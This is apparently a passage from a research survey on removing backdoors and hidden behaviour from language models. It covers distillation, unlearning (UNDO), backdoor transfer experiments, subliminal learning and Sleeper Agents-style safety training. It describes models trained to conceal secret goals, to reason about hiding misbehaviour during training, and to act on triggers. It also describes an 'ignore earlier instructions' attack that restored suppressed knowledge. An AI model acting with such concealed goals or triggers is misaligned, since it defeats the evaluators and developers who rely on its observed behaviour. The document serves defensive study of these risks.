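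Prasanna and colleagues found some evidence for such a period. Their teachers were 14 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to have a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests, and then not to admit it. When a prompt told the teachers to state their special goal, they admitted the habit in 22% of answers on average. Students that started from the ordinary Llama 3.3 admitted it in 65% of answers at the best point in their training. Choosing the best of 35 measurements explains little of this gap, since doing the same for the teachers would raise their figure only to about 26%. For some habits the students' rate rose and then fell, perhaps because they learned the habit before they learned to hide it. Students from a smaller Llama model with a different base reached only 18%, so the method may depend on a close relation between teacher and student.

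Greenblatt considers safety techniques based on distillation "mildly to moderately promising" overall. He adds that their low cost might make them surprisingly practical, but that it is hard to predict how well they would work.

### Suppressing a capability and removing it

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar idea and, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested it on capabilities that the developer can name. Unlearning means making a model lose such a capability, for example knowledge that helps people build weapons. The usual methods train the model to do badly on a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted capability and to keep doing well on a "retain set". To check whether the capability is gone or only suppressed, Lee and colleagues use a relearning attack, in which they train the model on the forget set again and see how quickly the capability returns.

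"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" first shows that a model can behave as if it had never had a capability and still recover it quickly. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained both the bilingual model and a randomly initialised model to match the oracle's outputs in both languages. The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both, but the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised model learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

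A developer would not normally have an oracle, because making one requires removing all the unwanted material from the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a teacher made by ordinary unlearning and tested the method on two tasks. The language task was to remove Korean from a model with 100 million parameters that had been trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The arithmetic task was to remove multiplication and division from a model with 300 million parameters while keeping addition and subtraction.

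Of the three unlearning methods they tried, the one they chose for their later experiments pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the forget set. It suppressed the unwanted capability almost completely. The language figures below convert the model's average loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct next token:

| What the researchers measured | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
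|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct English token | 1 in 139 | 1 in 147 |
| Probability of the correct Korean token | 1 in 32 | about 1 in 238,000 |
| Correct answers in addition and subtraction | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Correct answers in multiplication and division | 86.75% | 1.25% |

They distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same design that started with random weights. The relearning attack then ran for 500 training steps, or about eight million tokens in the language task and two million in the arithmetic task. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and at each point counted the result from whichever rate worked best for the attacker.

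The suppressed models quickly recovered the unwanted capability. The students took much longer with all three unlearning methods, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest student came from a teacher that still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and had fallen to 62% on addition and subtraction. A good student therefore seems to need a teacher that has lost the unwanted capability but kept most of its others.

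### Adding noise to reduce the cost

Training a student from random weights took as many steps as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper variant, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages a copy of the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) × (suppressed weights) + α × β × (random weights).

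α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random value. Distillation continues until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

More damage made the students more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took more training. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language task and 20% in the arithmetic task. The value of β mattered much less than that of α. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. The developer also had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

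The results were less impressive on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and tested it against seven kinds of relearning attack on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which measures hazardous knowledge in areas such as biology and computer security. UNDO made the model more resistant in every WMDP setting they tried, and a run took only about seven hours on one high-end processor. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods gave a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

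These Gemma runs used a light α of 0.25. Heavier damage ruined the model, as its MMLU scores after distillation show:

| α | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Each question has four possible answers, so 25% is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training data, since they distilled on only 300 million tokens and Google had trained Gemma on two trillion. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models did at α = 0.6, the repair would take 400–700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times as many as they used. A company might accept that much training for one student, particularly if it already planned to distil the model to make it cheaper to run, but it could hardly do the same for the 2,000 students in the worked example for Theorem 4.1.

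### Later work on removing known capabilities

Later research also shows that suppression alone is fragile. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that a standard unlearning method had suppressed. In another experiment, researchers edited the model's internal signals without changing its weights, which brought its score on the WMDP biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The survey also reports that unlearning can accidentally create something like a backdoor. The model learns to treat words from the forget set as triggers, so its answers get worse when those words appear in harmless questions.

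*DUET* (2026) supports distillation as a defence against prompt attacks, which are much weaker than retraining. Its teacher is a model prompted not to answer questions about Harry Potter. The prompt cut the model's score on such questions from 39.99 to 4.52, but a further instruction to ignore earlier instructions brought it back to 37.62. A student distilled from the prompted teacher resisted that instruction better, because it had no prompt to ignore.

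Methods other than distillation can also make unlearning last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step that changes minor components of a model's internal representations, which ordinary unlearning tends to leave mostly unchanged. The step reduced relearning on the WMDP biology and computer security questions with little or no loss on MMLU. A developer who only wants to remove a known capability may therefore have options that take less compute than training a student.

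### Keeping the student trustworthy

Greenblatt's proposal also requires the student to stay trustworthy as it gains abilities. Prasanna and colleagues tested a simple version of this with Llama 3.3 as the trusted student and a Qwen model better at mathematics as the teacher. They prompted the teacher to have a favourite animal, which stood in for misalignment. The distillation set was 60% ordinary chat and 40% mathematics, and they removed every answer that mentioned the animal or related words, or that an AI judge flagged.

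The student's accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 40% to 77%. Part of this gain came from learning the required answer format, because under more lenient marking the student started at 46%. But the share of answers in which it named the teacher's favourite animal also rose, from 1% to 34%, despite the filtering. The researchers then changed the distillation set in several ways:

| Distillation set | Accuracy in mathematics | Preference for the teacher's animal |
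|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, each used once | 77% | 34% |
| Same examples with reworded prompts | 78% | 22% |
| Same examples with answers reworded in chunks | 73% | 11% |
| Same examples with answers reworded as a whole | 53% | 5% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | about the same as the first row | 2% |

Repeating a small set worked best, perhaps because the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them. Prasanna and colleagues are unsure of the reason and do not know whether the method would work for real misalignment, which is far more complex than a favourite animal. Telling the student in a prompt during training that it loved the animal also worked well, but only when the prompt named the preference precisely, which a developer could not do without knowing what the problem was.

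Distillation can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary chat models with students distilled from teachers that reason at length before answering. On ordinary prompts, the students gave stereotyped answers 10.50% of the time, against 4.91% for the chat models. In one privacy test the students did better, leaking information in 5.12% of cases against 22.36%. A developer would therefore have to test even a trusted student for safety again after distillation.

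The student can also lose abilities. According to *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, training a model on a different model's answers often weakens its abilities, probably because it adopts a style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little further training in its original style restores most of what it lost. Prasanna and colleagues saw a similar dip early in training, when their student's accuracy in mathematics fell to between 15% and 25% before recovering.

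### Why an unknown trigger is harder

The unlearning results give some reason to hope that distillation can remove backdoors. The suppressed models could still recover Korean quickly, but this ability did not show in their outputs, and the students did not inherit it. Similarly, a backdoor in the teacher's weights does not show in its outputs on the distillation set if the trigger never appears there. Prasanna and colleagues tried to transfer such a backdoor to a clean student, and it did not transfer. However, they mention this attempt only briefly, and it involved one kind of backdoor.

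However, Lee and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove, and each stage of their method depended on this. They needed examples of Korean to suppress it in the teacher, and half of the distillation data was Korean, so the student learned directly from the teacher's useless answers to it. A defender who does not know the trigger has no such examples to use as a forget set, so the teacher's backdoor still works and the student could copy it.

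Adding noise to the old weights to create the student carries a further risk when the backdoor is unknown. At the α of 0.25 used on Gemma, the student starts with three-quarters of each old weight, and the distillation set may contain nothing that would train the backdoor out. A student with random weights, or a base model from before the tampering, starts without the backdoor, but it may take more compute to train or require the developer to have kept a clean copy.

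The defender would also struggle to check the result. Lee and colleagues could measure how slowly a student relearned Korean, but that test requires examples of the hidden behaviour. Slow relearning would also mean less for a backdoor, because a few examples can be enough to teach a model one bad response to one phrase, while Korean takes a great deal of data to learn.

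## Whether a student inherits hidden behaviour from clean-looking data

A student could inherit a backdoor even if no trigger appears in its distillation set, because planting the backdoor may also slightly change the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, and Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this by planting backdoors in language models and then distilling them. Students trained on clean text almost never picked up the backdoor. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities sometimes did, although the two research teams' results differ on this point.

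### Text and probabilities compared

Mansurov and colleagues trained two teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. One was made from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and the other from a Google Gemma model with about four billion. Each teacher had two students. One student started from the same original model as its teacher, and the other from a smaller model in the same family (0.6 billion parameters for Qwen and two billion for Gemma).

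The researchers made two kinds of distillation set, each with 3,000 examples. One used ordinary questions from a public collection called Dolly, and the other used number sequences for the teacher to continue. For each set, they trained some students on the text the teacher wrote and others on the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in that text. None of the students was trained on an example of the backdoor.

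Three of the triggers were arbitrary: a made-up word and two five-digit numbers. Backdoors designed to survive distillation also exist, as both groups note, and Mansurov and colleagues based their fourth trigger on that research. An AI judge decided whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers. On average, the models refused the following shares of triggered prompts:

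| Model | Three arbitrary triggers | Fourth trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Students before distillation | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Students trained on number sequences, text only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Students trained on ordinary questions, text only | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Students trained on number sequences, with probabilities | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Students trained on ordinary questions, with probabilities | 22.2% | 57.5% |

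Across all four triggers, students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.19% they refused before distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47%. The larger Gemma student had the highest rate of any student, refusing 85.5% of prompts with the fourth trigger.

Even these students did not copy the backdoor exactly. The teachers had learned a fixed refusal sentence, but the students refused in their own words, so the usual exact-match attack success rate was 0.0% for all of them. One student declined to write a database query on the grounds that the trigger word was not valid in the query language. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that the student had learned to refuse when the trigger appeared and made up a reason.

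However, they did not test the students on other strange strings, so some of these refusals may be a general reaction to odd-looking prompts. They also trained most of the students only once, so some of the differences between students may be due to chance.

### Why probabilities reveal more than text

If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher's written answers never show the trigger causing a refusal, but its probabilities can still shift slightly towards refusing. Suppose tampering raises the chance that a teacher opens an ordinary answer with "I'm sorry" from 0.1% to 1%. Among 3,000 written answers, about 30 would then begin with those words instead of three, and the rest would show no difference. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would receive the increase on all 3,000 prompts.

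Mansurov and colleagues measured an effect like this in a tampered Qwen teacher. On ordinary prompts, it gave each successive token of the refusal sentence a typical probability of about 76%. The original model gave about 0.7%, even on prompts with a trigger, which it had not been trained to respond to. A student is trained on the teacher's probabilities only at each position in the answers the teacher wrote. It can therefore learn that a refusal has become more likely to start, but it gets little information about how the sentence continues, which may be why the students worded their refusals differently.

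These backdoors were also fairly crude. The Qwen teachers refused about 5% of ordinary prompts, compared with about 0.5% for the original model, so the disagreement rate ε was far too high for Theorem 4.1 to give a useful guarantee. A subtler backdoor might leave less evidence in the probabilities.

But a small ε does not rule out a leak. The formal definition counts only inputs on which the output changes. A backdoor that almost never changes the teacher's text could still shift its output probabilities slightly on nearly every prompt. In the proof of Theorem 4.1, a sample that avoids the changed inputs is exactly what the original function would have produced. This can hold for text, but not for probabilities if the tampering has shifted all of them.

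### Prompts that contain the trigger

Sumit and colleagues studied what happens when the distillation set is not clean. They distilled teachers with three or four billion parameters into smaller students from the same family, which were Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion), Llama 3.2 (one billion) and Gemma 3 (one billion). The teachers refused requests that contained the string "tq". In training, the string appeared at random positions between words for some teachers and only at the end of the request for others. The researchers made three teachers for each combination of family and position.

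The students trained on 3,000 prompts, learning from both the teacher's text and its probabilities. In the main experiment, 150 of the prompts (5%) contained the trigger. For comparison, the researchers trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. They also tested every model on six other two-letter strings, such as "zx", to check whether it reacted only to "tq". They counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with the exact refusal sentence.

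| Family and position of the trigger | Teacher refuses on "tq" / on other strings | Distilled student refuses on "tq" / on other strings | Student without a teacher refuses on "tq" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 8% |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 10% |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 15% |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 92% |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 31% |
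| Gemma, end | 99.7% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 88% |

When the trigger was at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. A developer could therefore check the teacher thoroughly and still produce a backdoored student if an attacker had supplied some of the training prompts and answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest a trigger at the end is easier to learn because it always appears in the same place. A trigger at a random position appears in 150 different contexts, and students mostly learned it only with a teacher.

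The smallest student, Qwen's, needed the teacher to learn even a trigger at the end. Much of the teacher's help came from its ordinary answers. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities refused on "tq" 62% of the time, compared with 10% for one trained without a teacher, although the triggered examples had the same refusal in both cases. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's style is easier for a student to learn than human writing, which may leave more capacity for the few triggered examples.

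The trigger positions that activated a student's backdoor could also differ from those that activated its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of requests still refused 44% to 89% of requests that had it in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of these requests, but 85% to 88% of requests with the trigger at the end. Testing such a student only with the trigger in the middle could wrongly suggest that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

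With the trigger at the end, Qwen students refused 7% of triggered requests after training on 60 triggered prompts, 95% after 150 and 98% after 300. By the exposure calculation at the start of the report, a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would appear 60 times in a set of about 600,000. However, Sumit and colleagues always used 3,000 prompts in total, so their experiment cannot show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share matters more.

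When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor disappeared in every family. Students refused at most 2.4% of triggered requests, and their refusal rate for "tq" differed from the average for the other strings by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

This seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' results, because Sumit and colleagues also trained their students on probabilities. The main reason may be the scoring. Sumit and colleagues did not count refusals that were worded differently, and Mansurov and colleagues also found no transfer when they used a similar exact-match measure. The training also differed. Mansurov and colleagues trained only on probabilities in the relevant condition, and half of their students started from the same model as the teacher. With arbitrary triggers and ordinary questions, those students refused 29% of triggered prompts on average, compared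 with 15% for the other, smaller students. A shared starting model may have helped the backdoor transfer, although size could also explain the gap.

### Subliminal learning

A shared starting model also matters for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue number sequences. They removed any outputs that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student developed the same preference for owls, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

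Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and training sets of 10,000 number sequences each. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers to questions about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, up to 50.4% did.

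The effect mainly occurs when teacher and student start from the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between an animal and particular numbers is an accident of a model's weights. A teacher told to love owls might prefer certain digits for reasons unrelated to owls. A student with the same weights has the same accidental link, so learning those digits also pushes it towards owls. A student with different weights has different links, so the same digits need not have that effect.

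Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the transfer depends on meaning by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaning. Instead the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Adding noise only to the student would make the two models less alike, so these results do not mean that adding noise to a student makes it less safe.

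### What the one-step theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that gives it a trait. If the student then takes one small step to make its outputs more like the teacher's, the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs.

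A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table that gives the effect of each weight on each output the student copies. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is approximately

η × Jᵀ(JΔ),

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and Δ is η × |JΔ|². This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the copied outputs. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so the two factors no longer form a square and the overlap can be negative.

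The guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that if the teacher's weights have moved far from the shared start, the student's later steps need not follow the teacher's direction. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of that change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied whether a student inherits behaviour over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student had never trained on a digit, but it recognised 55.28% of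 real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

This works because the spare outputs and the digit outputs depend on the same internal features. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that, in the one-step case, adjusting those features to match the spare outputs cannot push the digit outputs away from the correct answer.

In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, the direction that improved copying was nearly perpendicular to the one that improved digit recognition. Their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. But the similarity was positive on about 78% of steps, and the small overlaps added up. When the researchers removed the overlap at each step, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. A defender usually couldn't do this, because calculating the overlap requires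 knowing the unwanted trait. Another defence, which kept the student close to its original outputs early in training, didn't require knowing the trait but left accuracy at 48.97%.

### Disagreements about language models

The mechanism of subliminal learning is less clear in language models. Blank and colleagues attribute most of it to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal signals. In their account, telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the number sequences the teacher writes. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the sequences eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed over half of its new preference. For four animals, adding the vector directly did not affect the model's preference, and the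 student did not learn that preference from number sequences either.

Hadley and Gultepe, by contrast, found that students learned a recognisable steering vector only if the researchers had created the teacher by adding one. When the teacher had received a written instruction instead, the students showed no such vector, though in some cases they learned the preference at least as well. The two research groups mostly used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

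Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. With the wolf preference, students mentioned wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they did this in three different models.

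Defenders should not yet rely on training all of a student's weights to prevent subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of their small network and still saw a strong effect. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent results in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how that service trained them. Even with LoRA, results vary widely. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal almost 100% of the time.

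### General traits and triggered behaviour

A preference for owls can affect everything a teacher writes, but a backdoor is mostly inactive without its trigger. This probably explains why general traits can pass through clean text while triggered behaviour mostly does not. Mansurov and colleagues compared the two directly. They distilled teachers trained on the questions of standard tests to see whether students would improve on those tests without seeing the questions.

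The clearest result came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The smallest Qwen student scored 50.00% before distillation and 56.31% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had trained on ARC questions. With an ordinary teacher, it scored 47.44%. The Gemma students barely changed, though the larger one had little room to improve.

The evidence from GPQA, a harder science test, is weaker. Students trained on number sequences gained 3.17 percentage points on average, but only one had an ordinary teacher for comparison. That student gained 2.02 points from the ordinary teacher and 3.54 from the teacher that had seen the questions. The difference is three of the test's 198 questions, which could easily be chance.

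The one-step theorem applies to both general and triggered behaviour. If a teacher's training step plants a backdoor, a student's first step towards the teacher's outputs cannot point away from that change. In practice, the effect may be too weak to matter. Mansurov and colleagues' same-size students started from the same model as the teacher, but training on text still gave them no measurable backdoor. Prasanna and colleagues' failed attempt to transfer a backdoor to a clean student, mentioned earlier, also suggests this.

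Deceptive alignment may share features of both categories. The sign that training is over acts as a trigger, but a deceptive model would also have its own aims, and these might slightly affect many of its ordinary answers, as a preference for a particular animal does. A student could then inherit the aims without ever seeing the trigger. Neither backdoor study tested this.

A general trait in the teacher can also become a conditional one in the student. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with an instruction at the start of each prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. Someone who tested it only with the Qwen instruction would have missed the trait.

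The student and teacher also do not always need to share a starting model. In the earlier experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, a Llama student picked up a Qwen teacher's favourite animal from ordinary chat and mathematics, despite careful filtering. Blank and colleagues' account may explain this. A steering vector has some effects that depend on the particular model and others that any model could learn from, such as a slight change in tone or subject. Number sequences contain almost nothing of the second kind, but ordinary text contains plenty, and a filter can miss some of it.

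### How closely students copy their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports experiments on image classifiers in which students often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. This challenged engineers' long-held assumption that a student with enough capacity and data would reproduce its teacher. In one experiment, where teacher and student had the same design, adding artificial images to the distillation set made the student agree with its teacher more often but lowered its test accuracy.

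Later work broadly supports this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that no student always gave the same top answer as its teacher, though on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. On two sets of mathematics problems, the relation was negative.

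A student can be useful without copying everything its teacher does, which helps a defender who wants to remove a backdoor. Training reduces average error, and behaviour that appears on very few examples contributes little to that average, so a student is likely to lose it sooner than behaviour that affects most answers. This is only a tendency, since Sumit and colleagues' Gemma students kept most of their backdoors while losing much of their accuracy on a general knowledge test.

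Runtime detection that flags disagreements between teacher and student will also flag the student's ordinary copying mistakes. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, Llama teachers with a trigger at the end answered 57% of the general knowledge questions correctly, and their students answered 44% correctly. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 13% of the questions, all of which were unrelated to the backdoor. At that rate, an alarm would flag at least 130,000 of every million ordinary requests.

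### Choosing the data, the student and the signal

For a defender worried about a rare trigger, training the student on the teacher's text is safer than training it on the teacher's probabilities, and may not sacrifice much performance. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests with ordinary questions, students averaged 31.06% on GPQA with either method. On ARC-Challenge, students scored 75.90% with text and 75.24% with probabilities. These results come from small models and two multiple-choice tests, so a developer distilling a much larger model might see a bigger difference.

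Training on text protects the student only if the prompts contain no triggers. The defender can write the prompts or take them from sources an attacker could not have influenced. The defender can also discard answers that make no sense, such as a refusal to give a recipe. This filter would catch the crude backdoors in both studies but could easily miss a small security hole in a long program.

It is useful to compare the student with a second one trained on the same prompts without the teacher. If the second student also shows the bad behaviour, the prompts or their human answers are the cause, and replacing the teacher would not help. Sumit and colleagues also recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the suspected trigger in several positions and with similar strings that should have no effect. Nief and colleagues' results suggest repeating the tests with different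 opening instructions, including the one used in training. A defender who does not know the trigger can run only some of these tests.

The best choice of student depends on which hidden behaviour the defender is worried about. The base model in Greenblatt's proposal predates whatever went wrong in reinforcement learning, but it shares most of its training history with the teacher, which makes subliminal learning more likely. This risk seems small for a backdoor with a rare trigger if the student trains on text, and larger for a general tendency such as reward hacking. A student from an unrelated model family should be less prone to subliminal learning, but it may lose some of its abilities when it trains on another model's answers, and it can still learn traits that show in ordinary text.

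A defender also has to allow for the narrow scope of these experiments. Both backdoor studies used teachers with at most about four billion parameters, and in both the hidden behaviour was a refusal, which instruction-trained models can already produce. A backdoor that requires the student to learn something new, such as how to write a particular security hole, might be harder to pass on by accident, but neither study tested one.

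## Whether regularised retraining removes hidden behaviour or only masks it

A defender can retrain the suspect model under a constraint instead of training a fresh student. This usually takes far less compute, and in published tests it has often cut the attack success rate from over 90% to a few per cent. However, a model that no longer shows backdoor behaviour may still contain most of the mechanism that produced it, and a little further training can then bring the behaviour back.

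The main difficulty is that the suspect model, unlike a fresh student, starts with the backdoor. It already answers clean inputs well, so more training on them barely changes its weights. The constraint has to change the weights responsible for the backdoor, although the defender does not know which ones they are.

### Sleeper Agents and ordinary safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. Hubinger described the design in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024.

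Some of the models also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to hide their goal during training and pursue it after release. The researchers used these models to represent deceptive alignment. Other models learned the same behaviour without written reasoning, which is closer to what an outside attacker would plant.

The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three:

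- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would prefer
- adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well.

According to Hubinger, all the safety training used the 2023 setting, and the training process had no access to the written reasoning. The scoring models heavily penalised code with security holes, so the backdoor should have disappeared if the training had carried over from 2023 to 2024. Hubinger recalls that the people he talked to were split about evenly on whether it would carry over, and both sides thought the answer was obvious. The training carried over in some models but not in others.

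Model size mattered most. The backdoor survived safety training in the largest models, and reasoning about deception made it more persistent. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it even easier to remove. The paper is therefore evidence that some backdoors survive safety training, but not that all do.

Hubinger and colleagues also distilled away the reasoning by training models on the reasoning models' answers alone. The backdoor persisted, so it did not depend on the model writing out a deceptive plan each time.

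*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour better. Developers who tested such a model on inputs that only resembled its trigger would have seen less unsafe behaviour, even though the real trigger still activated the backdoor.

The study provides limited evidence about deceptive alignment. The researchers trained the models to deceive, so the results do not show how likely deception is to arise by itself. They also compared deceptive reasoning only with no reasoning, so written reasoning on another subject might have made the backdoor just as persistent.

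*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) used a trigger closer to one a deceptive model might rely on. Its models misbehaved when they read news headlines about events after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively, but it worked less well on backdoors with simpler triggers. A model probably recognises such a headline less reliably than a fixed phrase, which may make the behaviour easier to remove. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested, and all the models were modest in size, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

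### Two methods from image classification

Researchers first developed many of the constraints for image classifiers. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assumed that the defender has a backdoored classifier and 5% of its clean training data, but no clean model and no knowledge of the trigger. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on the clean images, then uses the copy as the teacher and the original as the student.

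The student learns to label the clean images correctly and to match the teacher's "attention maps", which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. The objective is

loss = (error on the true label) + β × Σ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖,

where the sum runs over several layers, and A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps. At each point in the image, the map adds up the squared outputs of all the layer's channels. A point where two channels output 4 and 0 therefore scores 16, while a point where both output 2 scores only 8. Squaring draws attention to places where a few channels respond very strongly, as they might to a trigger. Dividing each map by its overall size means that only the pattern matters.

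Li and colleagues made the teacher by fine-tuning alone, which left an average attack success rate of 37.4% over six attacks. Training the student to match the teacher's attention reduced the rate to 7.2%. With 20% of the clean training data, the student's rate fell to nearly zero.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, investigated why fine-tuning alone is a weak defence against backdoors. In one test, fine-tuning for 100 passes through a set of clean images reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The model already fitted those images, so the gradients were tiny and most weights hardly moved. They also noticed that the units most involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights.

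Their method looks for a "flat minimum", a set of weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. In symbols, it solves

min over w of [ max over v of L(w + v) ], with ‖T⁻¹v‖ ≤ ρ.

Here w stands for the weights, v for a small change to them, L for the loss on clean images and ρ for the permitted size of the change. The table T scales this limit so that large weights can change more than small ones. At each training step, the method finds the permitted change v that raises L the most, calculates the gradient at w + v and uses it to adjust the original weights. A model that fits its clean images perfectly can still have a high loss at w + v, so it continues to learn when ordinary fine-tuning would stall. The defender again needs only a small share of the clean training data.

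The two papers tested several of the same methods, each with 5% of the clean data:

| Method | Attack success, Li and colleagues (six attacks) | Accuracy | Attack success, Zhu and colleagues (ten attacks) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% | 38.8% | 91.8% |
| Pruning inactive units, then fine-tuning | 67.0% | 80.5% | 21.7% | 92.1% |
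| Attention matching | 7.2% | 80.8% | 23.7% | 91.5% |
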